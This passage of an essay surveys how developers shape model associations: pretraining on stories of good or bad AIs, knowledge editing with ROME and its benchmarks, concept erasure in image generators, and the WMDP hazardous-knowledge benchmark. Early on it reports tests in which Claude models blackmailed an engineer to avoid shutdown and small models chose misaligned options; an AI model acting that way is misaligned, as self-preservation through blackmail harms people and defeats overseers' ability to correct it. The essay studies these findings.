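| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so neither ordinary text nor the stories of bad AIs gave the models a clear overall preference for misaligned choices. The stories also made no difference in situations they didn't cover. Removing AI discussion helped, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories caused the misaligned choices.

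The evidence for adding good examples is much stronger, because the effect carried over to new situations and survived later training as an assistant. When Tice and colleagues told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on examples of well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. These were small models answering two-option questions, which is very different from an AI acting on its own.

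Adding a new association thus worked better than removing the old one. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so the model still learns what misbehaviour looks like.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found something similar in larger models made by the AI company Anthropic. In a fictional test, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the company's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had a general expectation about AIs, but it isn't evidence that the expectation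 came from fiction.

Those principles appear in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes Claude as a new kind of entity that need not see itself through earlier ideas of AI, and specifically as "not the robotic AI of science fiction". It adds that existing fears about AI don't necessarily apply to Claude, which may be able to prove them wrong. Anthropic is telling the model not to apply the stories to itself, without asking it to forget them.

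Anthropic has an interest in how people and models think about AI, which is a reason for outsiders to check this decision. The same document says that current models, including Claude, may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A model that no longer associated AI with danger at all would be less able to explain that risk to a user who asked.

### Six possible deciders and the word *mother*

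The definition of *mother* can be disputed, even though the word seems as clearly female as *queen* and Bolukbasi and colleagues used it with *father* to find the gender direction. Motherhood can involve giving birth, being a genetic parent or bringing up a child, and these don't always go together. The possible deciders differ on two cases, a woman who has adopted a child and a transgender man who has given birth. The entries for crowd workers and for the people concerned are guesses.

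| Decider | Is the adoptive woman a mother? | Is the man who gave birth a mother? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary (WordNet) | No | Depends on the meaning of *woman* |
| Crowd workers | Almost certainly yes | Probably a split vote |
| The people concerned | Yes | They disagree |
| English law | Yes, after an adoption order | Yes |
| Developer's word list | Gives no answer | Gives no answer, but marks any mother as female |
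| Application | Yes for a school, no for a maternity ward | Yes for a maternity ward, his choice for a school |

WordNet defines a mother as a woman who has given birth to a child. Taken literally, this excludes adoptive mothers, whom nearly every English speaker would include. A dictionary is convenient because its definitions are already written, but its editors wrote them for readers who could supply what they left out.

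Crowd workers could correct that mistake, since their judgments are good evidence of how people ordinarily use a word. They are worse judges of unusual cases, where a majority vote hides disagreement. Hafner and colleagues similarly object that training models on human ratings may reinforce whatever idea of gender the raters hold. Seaborn and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to assume a person is a man when no gender is given.

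The people a word describes know best how it harms them to be called by it or denied it. But adoptive mothers, birth mothers and transgender parents don't all share one view, so someone would have to decide whom to ask.

Courts have had to rule on some disputed definitions. Freddy McConnell, a transgender man who was legally male when he gave birth, wanted to be registered as his child's father or parent. The High Court in London ruled in 2019 that he was the child's mother because the word referred to the person who had given birth, so in this legal sense a mother could be male. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that *woman* in the Equality Act 2010 refers to biological sex, but said it was not defining the word for other purposes. A court can hear both sides and give reasons, but its ruling covers one country and often one statute.

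A developer's ruling takes effect immediately and everywhere the model is used, which is a reason to publish it. The developer can also defer to usage. Anthropic does this for ethical words, which its constitution says generally mean whatever they normally mean in context. Deferring to usage works well for an adoptive mother but less well for McConnell, where people disagree about the normal meaning.

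The application is usually the best basis for choosing a definition, because it supplies a purpose. A maternity ward needs to know who is pregnant, and a school needs to know whom to telephone. A form could ask for exactly that information and avoid the dispute. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it needs to represent all the senses of *mother* and use context to choose between them. None of the six deciders gives a reason to remove the association between *mother* and *female*, which is right in nearly every case. The model should still be able to set it aside for someone like McConnell once the text makes clear who he is.

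## Editing one fact: which other beliefs should change

When Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, no definition needs revising, but someone updating a language model still has to decide which of its other answers should change. The model should now give a different league and country of residence for Messi, but the same birthplace. In Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web, few facts can change without affecting others.

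Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain). An edit replaces the object. The triple contains no information about which other beliefs should change, so researchers need another way to decide the scope of the edit.

### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, by adding noise to a prompt and then restoring one part of the model's activity at a time, as Limisiewicz and colleagues later did for DAMA. They used 1,000 prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) could complete correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.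 Restoring a run of middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last word raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention, which moves information between words, raised it by only 1.6 points there.

ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a memory. A vector *k*, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives a vector *v*, the value, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME computes the subject's key *k*<sub>\*</sub> by averaging over several short contexts. It then searches for a value *v*<sub>\*</sub> that makes the model predict the new object, and changes the matrix to

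$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here *C* records how keys vary together in ordinary Wikipedia text. The added part is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*<sub>\*</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

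The fraction measures how closely *k* resembles the edited key. If it is 0.2, the output for *k* changes a fifth as much as the output for the edited subject. The edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact implies anything about them.

The blog post *But is it really in Rome* edited GPT-2 to associate *cheese* with cow's poop instead of milk. The edit had no effect on *fromage*, the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed the answers for *cheddar*, *feta* and *gouda*.

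*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works, so ROME's success doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### What the standard tests hold fixed

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false facts, one of which places Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object (Glasgow) is more probable than the old one (Ankara). Generalisation is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Specificity is calculated on other subjects that share the old object, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which is also in Ankara. It is the percentage of these for which the old object is still more probable than the new one.

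| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These scores effectively define an edit's scope as changing rewordings of the fact but not facts about similar subjects. They don't measure any other beliefs about Gazi University, including which country it is in and whether it is still a university.

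Meng and colleagues tried to protect what they call a subject's essence. While ROME searches for the new value, a penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after a phrase like "Gazi University is a". This protects whatever the model tends to predict there, even if it isn't essential to the subject. For example, the model could easily continue "Pierre Curie is a" with *physicist*, which should change if an edit makes medicine his field.

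"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" does not score whether a subject's essence survives an edit. Instead, it examines "essence drift" in sample texts printed in an appendix, and notes that drift is easier to spot by reading than to measure. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office". The larger GPT-J still described it as a game. One of the paper's automatic scores could rise when essence drift occurs, because it compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about subjects that already have the new property. A passage about office software may resemble articles on Microsoft products more closely than a passage about a Sonic game does.

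Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that ROME works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks. In *But is it really in Rome*, a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." After another edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model gave Spanish as the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon." These are a few hand-picked examples, but a larger benchmark showed the same kind of failure.

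### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
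|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince has the same mother as before |

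The paper's abstract gives the dataset's size as 5,000 edits, but the breakdown in the paper adds up to 4,000. Half are recent additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the rest are invented changes to random or popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program used them to generate the questions from Wikidata, so these rules determine what counts as a consequence of an edit. The researchers scored only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer correctly before the edit.

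After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL answered 26.5% of the logical generalisation questions correctly and about 38% of each kind of compositional question. It almost always applied an edit when a question used another name for the same subject. The most worrying score was 37.6% on relation specificity, which tests whether the model still repeats facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. Some of the failures were vague or irrelevant answers instead of false ones, but the score is still far below ROME's 75.4% on CounterFact's specificity test, which asks only about other subjects.

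Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began each prompt with "Imagine that" and the edited fact, then asked the question. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by more than 29 percentage points on average. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups of edits, but scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalisation. In a sample of 100 of its answers to logical questions, it declined to answer 49 times. Cohen and colleagues count this as a failure, but "unknown" may be correct when an edit leaves the answer open.

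When an edit makes Carminowe Prince's brother, it is unclear whether Prince's mother should change. Under relation specificity, she should stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule for logical consequences under which siblings have the same mother, and that rule would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. A model could equally replace Carminowe's mother with Prince's, or make the two men half-brothers. All of these answers are consistent with the edit, so choosing between them requires something beyond it.

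### Choosing what to assume

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the missing ingredient a deduction anchor, meaning the part of a model's existing knowledge that one assumes to be true throughout the edit. Suppose that an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. Different anchors then give different results:

| Anchor | What follows | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | The Eiffel Tower is in Japan | The Eiffel Tower is in France |
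| The Eiffel Tower is in France | Tokyo is in France | Tokyo is in Japan |

In symbols, let *K* be the model's knowledge, *E* the edit, *A* the anchor, and *B*(·) everything that follows logically from a set of sentences. The knowledge to remove, *D*, and the knowledge after the edit, *K*′, are

$$D=\{p\in K:\ \neg p\in B(A\cup E)\},\qquad K'=B\big((K\setminus D)\cup E\big)$$

If the anchor is empty, both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" stay, because the edit contradicts neither by itself. But together with the edit they form a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Anchoring every fact that the edit doesn't contradict by itself fails for the same reason, because the anchor then includes both sentences. Liu and colleagues argue that most earlier work implicitly used an empty anchor and that RippleEdits used the largest one.

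Liu and colleagues propose describing an event instead of stating a bare fact. In one example, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023 and takes up the piano in 2024. The story makes clear that her years as a violinist still happened, which "Toko Yasuda plays the piano" does not. Similarly, a story in which Japan buys the Eiffel Tower and rebuilds it in Tokyo would leave Tokyo in Japan. The anchor, meaning the facts held fixed, still depends on how the story is written, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn about 15,000 CounterFact edits into events.

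They then tested a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well its text agreed with a single event. The unedited model scored 0.324, and editing it with ROME raised this only to 0.331. Their own method, Self-Edit, reached 0.512 by fine-tuning the model on questions and answers it had generated about the events. Putting the event in the prompt scored 0.726, but putting 59 events in the prompt scored 0.426, below Self-Edit. For one question in five, the event gave no answer, so the right response was "I don't know". Self-Edit's F-score for recognising these questions was only about 0.3, so it learned the edits better than it learned which questions they left unanswered.

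All of these models are far weaker than those of 2026, and some newer editing studies still use older models. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applied several editing methods to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and ran a smaller test of ROME on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's accuracy on ripple effects rose with model size, up to 20 billion parameters, so a larger current model might do better.

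But better reasoning could also make an underspecified edit more disruptive. Liu and colleagues told several models that a city was near a city in another country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, and those that reasoned better seemed to lose more certainty. A model that can work out more of an edit's implications has more conflicts to resolve when nobody has specified which beliefs to keep.

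### Edits with no answer key

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that for many edits nobody can say what the right result would be. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

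The right response to an edit also depends on background beliefs. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, how likely it should think the animal is to be venomous depends on what it already believes about vertebrates. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Someone who marks a model's answer wrong may therefore be objecting to its other beliefs rather than to how it handled the edit.

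Deciding what else should change is even harder when the edited fact is a core belief. Hase and colleagues would like to test editing methods on core beliefs, because a method that worked on them would probably work on any belief. But if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The history of the solar system would also have to be different, in ways nobody can list. A listener might even conclude that the edit had changed the meaning of *cheese* rather than a belief about the moon.

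To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from Wikidata. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on sentences about people, places and other things, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as an ideally rational agent. Some properties in this world make others more likely. For example, a person's university affects their probable occupation. After an edit to the university, the ideal agent calculates the new probability of each occupation as

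$$p(\text{occupation}\mid\text{person})=\sum_{u}p(\text{occupation}\mid u)\;p(u\mid\text{person})$$

where *u* ranges over universities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit makes the agent 95% sure that a woman attended university A and leaves a 5% chance of university B. If 60% of A's former students and 10% of B's are politicians, the chance that she is one is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5%.

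Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a form of fine-tuning that other studies had found competitive with ROME. The model learned every edited fact they tested. But when the ideal agent would change its answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the edited model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It could also learn that a woman had attended a university without accepting a sentence stating that this claim "is true".

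The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. They also specified by hand which properties depend on which for their ideal agent, so the link between university and occupation stayed fixed while the university changed. That link is contingent, so an editor who protected only definitional associations would have no reason to keep it. Without it, changing the university would not change the agent's belief about the person's occupation.

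### Ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up

Logicians studied this problem long before anyone edited a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. Someone who accepts a sentence that contradicts the set must give up others, and logic alone seldom determines which.

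Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988), in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment*, ranked beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant someone would be to give them up. When beliefs conflict, the less entrenched ones are given up first. A belief must be at least as entrenched as any belief that implies it. For instance, "Tokyo is in Japan" must be at least as entrenched as "Tokyo is the largest city in Japan", because anyone who gave up the first would have to give up the second. Only logical truths have the highest rank.

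Entrenchment can be used to choose an anchor. Most people would give up their belief about the Eiffel Tower's location before their belief about Tokyo's, so an edit that put the tower in Tokyo would move the tower to Japan rather than moving Tokyo to France. Entrenchment could also help prevent essence drift. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 essay, recommends changing what a model believes without harming its ontology, roughly its view of what kinds of things there are. An editor could follow this advice by ranking "*Sonic Drift 2* is a game" above "Sega developed *Sonic Drift 2*". Because entrenchment comes in degrees, an editor can also use it to rank the many associations that are neither clearly definitional nor clearly contingent.

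A belief can be hard to give up without being true by definition, as the example of black dogs showed, so entrenchment does not measure meaning. A developer who kept the most entrenched associations would sensibly keep the one between the moon and rock, even though that association is not part of the word's meaning.

A developer also cannot find the right ranking by measuring how strongly a model holds each association. In the Wikipedia embedding, *nurse* was more female than *queen*, so ranking by strength would protect the stereotype that nurses are women ahead of the definition of a queen as a woman. People could supply the ranking instead, but *Belief Revision* points out that such rankings may reflect personal preferences. Lindström and Rabinowicz changed the AGM theory to allow several equally reasonable revisions of the same beliefs, which suits the case of Obama and Trudeau.

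## Changing or erasing a whole concept

Changing a concept can affect everything it covers. If someone redefines *publisher*, thousands of companies may stop being publishers. Someone who erases *vehicle* from an image generator may have to erase cars and buses too. Whoever makes the change has to decide which of the concept's members, properties and neighbouring concepts should change with it.

### Rewriting a definition

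*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptEdit, a benchmark for replacing one category's definition with another's. It covers 452 categories from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The new definition for *military person*, for example, can come from a related category, such as *jockey*, or an unrelated one, such as *settlement*.

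A measure called instance change tests whether former members leave the category. The model answers whether a member belongs to the category, before and after the edit. If *I* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is the average of

$$I_{\text{before}}-I_{\text{after}}$$

Victoria University Press, for instance, is a member of the concept *publisher*. Suppose an edit gives *publisher* the definition of *skyscraper*, "very tall building". The score is 1 if the unedited model classifies the press as a publisher and the edited model does not. The score is 0 if the edited model still classifies it as one.

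The table gives the results when the new definition came from a related category. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

| Method | Accuracy on new definition, Llama 2 7B | Instance change, Llama 2 7B | Instance change, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% | 10.6% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

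After fine-tuning, the models could state the new definition but did not apply it. GPT-4 judged 366 of the fine-tuned Llama 2's definitions closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one, yet the model still placed almost all members in their original categories.

The measure has some weaknesses. The scores are all multiples of 1/452, so the test seems to have used one member per category. It also includes no questions about whether skyscrapers have become publishers, so a model that answered no to everything after the edit would get a perfect score. Every question follows two worked examples, one of which gives FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, as a member of the category *publisher*. After an edit to *publisher*, that example contradicts the new definition.

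Later work also found that a concept's old members tend to remain members when its definition changes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to make successive ConceptEdit edits to one Llama 2 model. Instance change was 25% after 20 edits and 10% after 100. They conclude that ROME changes a definition without changing which things the model counts as members. The 20-edit figure is better evidence of this, because after 100 edits the model was badly damaged and reproduced only 28% of the new definitions.

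Keeping a concept's old members isn't always a mistake. In Putnam's example, people who discovered that pencils were living things could go on calling the same objects pencils. Someone told that publishers are very tall buildings might likewise reject the claim, or assume that *publisher* has acquired a second sense. ConceptEdit requires the new definition to replace the old one, but the edit is just a sentence that doesn't specify this.

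### Moving a member to another category

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) moves a member from one category to another without changing the categories themselves. If an edit makes a cobra a dog, the model should infer that cobras bark and play fetch. The benchmark has 976 such edits across 41 categories, and each edit stays within a broad group such as animals or vehicles.

Powell and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B to move a member of one category into another, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about that member's properties. Consistency is the accuracy on properties that should change, and invariance is the accuracy on properties that the old and new categories share. Nineteen people answered the same kind of question after being told to imagine the change.

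| | New category accepted | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Edit in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | not tested | 86% | 91% |

Random guessing would give about 25%, so the fine-tuned model learned that a cobra was a dog but inferred almost nothing from it. ROME and the prompt did better, but only about half as well as people.

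Barking belongs to the stereotype of a dog, in Putnam's sense, and not to the definition. People still transferred such properties to the new member, and TAXI counts this as correct. Protecting only definitional associations would lose these inferences, just as it would lose the one from university to occupation. TAXI tests only the properties of whole categories, so it doesn't cover the harder question of whether a cobra that has become a dog still has a hood, on which people might well disagree.

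*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) tests what happens when an edit adds a single property to a concept. If olives are made of metal, for example, they should also be inedible. After the edits, correlated properties like this became more probable, while the concept's original properties became less probable. That is right for some original properties, such as being a salad ingredient, but a metal olive could still be green.

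### Steering an image generator towards a substitute

Most research on erasing whole concepts uses image generators called diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes part of it. The prompt influences these predictions, so the same starting noise can become a dog or a church.

To erase a concept, developers usually choose a substitute, which is often an empty prompt. They keep a copy of the original model and train the edited one to respond to the unwanted concept as the original responds to the substitute. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the usual objective as

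$$\min_{\theta'}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2$$

Here *ε* is the predicted noise, *θ* the original weights and *θ*′ the edited ones. The first term moves the erased concept *c<sub>e</sub>* to the substitute *c<sub>t</sub>*, and the second keeps the response to a neutral prompt *c<sub>n</sub>* the same. If *c<sub>e</sub>* is "English springer", a breed of spaniel, the formula doesn't specify what should happen to other spaniels or to dogs in general.

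Bui and colleagues chose 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments. They erased one object at a time and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still draw the others. When they substituted an empty prompt for the English springer, the erasure worked completely, but the model also became much worse at drawing the other four dog breeds. Outside that group, only the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) were affected, and the model had drawn both poorly to begin with.

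They then compared substitutes. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best substitute was a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel. A user who asks for a springer spaniel then gets a different dog, so the model still treats the word as the name of a dog.

Their own method searches for a suitable substitute automatically. When they erased five of ten easily recognised objects at once, it preserved the other five in 95.6% of images, compared with 97.6% for the original model. UCE, an earlier method, preserved them in only 49.5%. Erasing several concepts together can therefore spread the damage further.

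An edited model that passes such tests may still contain the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a concept less likely to appear from disrupting the guidance that leads the model to it. If an edit only disrupts the guidance from one word, another word may still lead to the same picture.

### Should erasing *vehicle* erase *car*?

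A car is a vehicle by definition, so a model that can't draw vehicles shouldn't be able to draw cars. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) adopt this standard in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They arranged 79 everyday objects under 11 broader categories and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". Erasing a concept should remove everything below it in this hierarchy and leave everything else unchanged.

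Six erasure methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. After the methods erased *vehicle*, prompts for particular vehicles still produced vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. After they erased *food*, the models could still draw a large pizza. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left the score above 80%.

The methods also damaged concepts they should have left alone. Accuracy across all such concepts fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the worst losses among those most similar to the erased concept. Models that had lost "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. Attributes of an erased object sometimes moved to another object in the picture, so that a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird.

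Some things are harder to classify as vehicles than cars are. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park would cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Saha and colleagues count bicycles as vehicles, which makes sense for someone who wants street scenes without traffic. A toy shop that erased vehicles for the same reason would probably want to keep toy cars.

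Researchers also disagree about whether subtypes should be erased along with a concept. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) lists *kitten* as a synonym of *cat*, to be erased with it, but *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a neighbour, to be preserved. A method that removes kittens along with cats would therefore score higher on the first paper's test and lower on the second's.

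This affects the main result of *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, which is that thorough erasure must damage related concepts. The paper defines an overlap *κ*, the share of a concept's region in the model's internal activity that other concepts also occupy. If no prompt may produce the erased concept with a probability above *ε*, then the average shift *γ* in the activity for other concepts satisfies

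$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where *L* limits how quickly the pictures can change as the activity changes. More overlap or stricter erasure therefore means more damage. In tests of 13 methods, none both erased its target thoroughly and preserved the neighbours well. STEREO, one of the most thorough, scored 32.0% for preserving the neighbours of *castle*, which had an overlap of 0.27, but only 1.8% for those of *dog*, which had an overlap of 0.89.

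However, the neighbours of *dog* include *puppy* and *labrador*. A model that can no longer draw dogs can't draw a labrador, so part of the damage to neighbours is successful erasure. For *horse*, the neighbour *mare* accounts for 0.78 of an overlap of 0.81. A mare is a horse by definition, so no method could remove every horse and keep the mares, however the model represented them. Donkeys aren't horses, so the conflict between erasing horses and preserving donkeys is a better test of the theory.

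Amara and colleagues give clearer evidence of unwanted damage, since the neighbours they use for *cat* include *tiger* and *cheetah*. Across ten such concepts, four of the five methods reduced how often models drew visually similar things correctly from 85% to about 65%. With UCE the rate was 83%, but models still drew the erased concept 42% of the time. Adding animals such as tigers to the retain set helped protect them but also let cats reappear.

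Erasing subtypes can damage the broader concept too. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing a person as they erased more celebrities. To prevent this, they group the targets under broader concepts and restrict the edit to directions that should leave those concepts unchanged. A language model chooses the broader concepts, placing jays and macaws under *bird* and the actor Aaron Paul under *person*. If it had placed him under *man* or *actor* instead, the method would have protected a different concept.

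### Nudity and pictures of women

Nudity means a lack of clothing, so the word applies to men and women alike, but Stable Diffusion associates it mainly with women. In a count from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), images generated from the one-word prompt "nudity" showed 89 exposed female body parts and one exposed male body part.

Some of this imbalance probably comes from the training pictures. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of male nudes at the waist but covered or left out the genitals in only 18% of female nudes. Some male figures had female genitals, which suggests the training data contained more female nudity.

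Methods that erase nudity through the word can inherit the imbalance. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a widely used method, ESD, which it trained to remove nudity with that single word. The 2024 count compares several methods on a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images:

| Method | Female body parts | Male body parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56 |
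| ESD | 15 | 13 |
| UCE | 37 | 27 |
| CA | 7 | 19 |
| SA | 48 | 4 |

ESD removed 93% of the exposed female parts and 77% of the male ones. CA left more male parts than female ones, although there were far fewer male parts before removal. Only SA removed a larger share of the male parts. A developer who wants to remove nudity in general therefore has to check images of men and women separately.

Erasing nudity shouldn't change how a model draws a clothed woman, but it might, because the model's representation of nudity is partly a representation of women. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that nudity was strongly linked to female breasts, and that preserving *person* would do more to protect feet. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), one of the directions learned for the concept "sexual" had *kaitlyn*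 among its strongest associations, alongside *nudes* and *nude*. Removing that direction could affect an ordinary portrait of someone called Kaitlyn. Counting exposed body parts can't detect such effects, so a better test would compare pictures of clothed women and men before and after the edit.

A developer who wants to erase nudity also has to define it, and decide whether to keep pictures of breastfeeding or classical sculpture. Many people count a bare chest as nudity on a woman but not on a man, so differences in how a model treats men and women can come from the way people use the word as well as from the training data. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses a list of nine terms for nudity that includes male genitals but not female ones. This may compensate for the model's existing association of nudity with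 women, but it also shows how much the erased concept depends on the words chosen.

### The relations that methods preserve

These results suggest which relations the methods treat as part of a concept. In image generators, synonyms usually disappear with the target. For example, *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) found that erasing *Mickey Mouse* also erased *Mickey* but largely spared *Mouse*. Subtypes often survive, as cars did when *vehicle* was erased, while similar concepts at the same level are degraded. Definitions require nearly the reverse, since a car is a vehicle but a Clumber spaniel is not an English springer.

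ROME's edits to language models don't follow definitions closely either. After an edit changes a category's definition, most members stay in the category, and an individual moved to a new category takes on fewer than half of the properties it should.

Developers choose the word to erase, the substitute and the examples to retain, but these relations mostly depend on how the model already represents the concepts. Researchers make more explicit choices when they design tests, but they disagree, for example about *kitten*. A developer can instead list the subtypes to remove. Saha and colleagues tried this with variants such as "red couch" and "large couch", and found that erasing them one after another removed couches more effectively than erasing them all at once.

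## Hazardous knowledge: what to remove and what to keep

A dictionary can help someone decide whether *nurse* should keep its link with *female*, but not whether *virus* should keep its link with *weapon*. The meaning of *virus* doesn't indicate which facts about viruses are dangerous, and many of the dangerous ones are dual-use. Experts therefore have to decide which facts are too dangerous for a model to know. Publishing a list of the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, a problem that researchers on stereotypes don't face.

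### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

The usual solution is to test a model on less dangerous knowledge from the same fields. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions for this purpose, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They described the stages of an attack, then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

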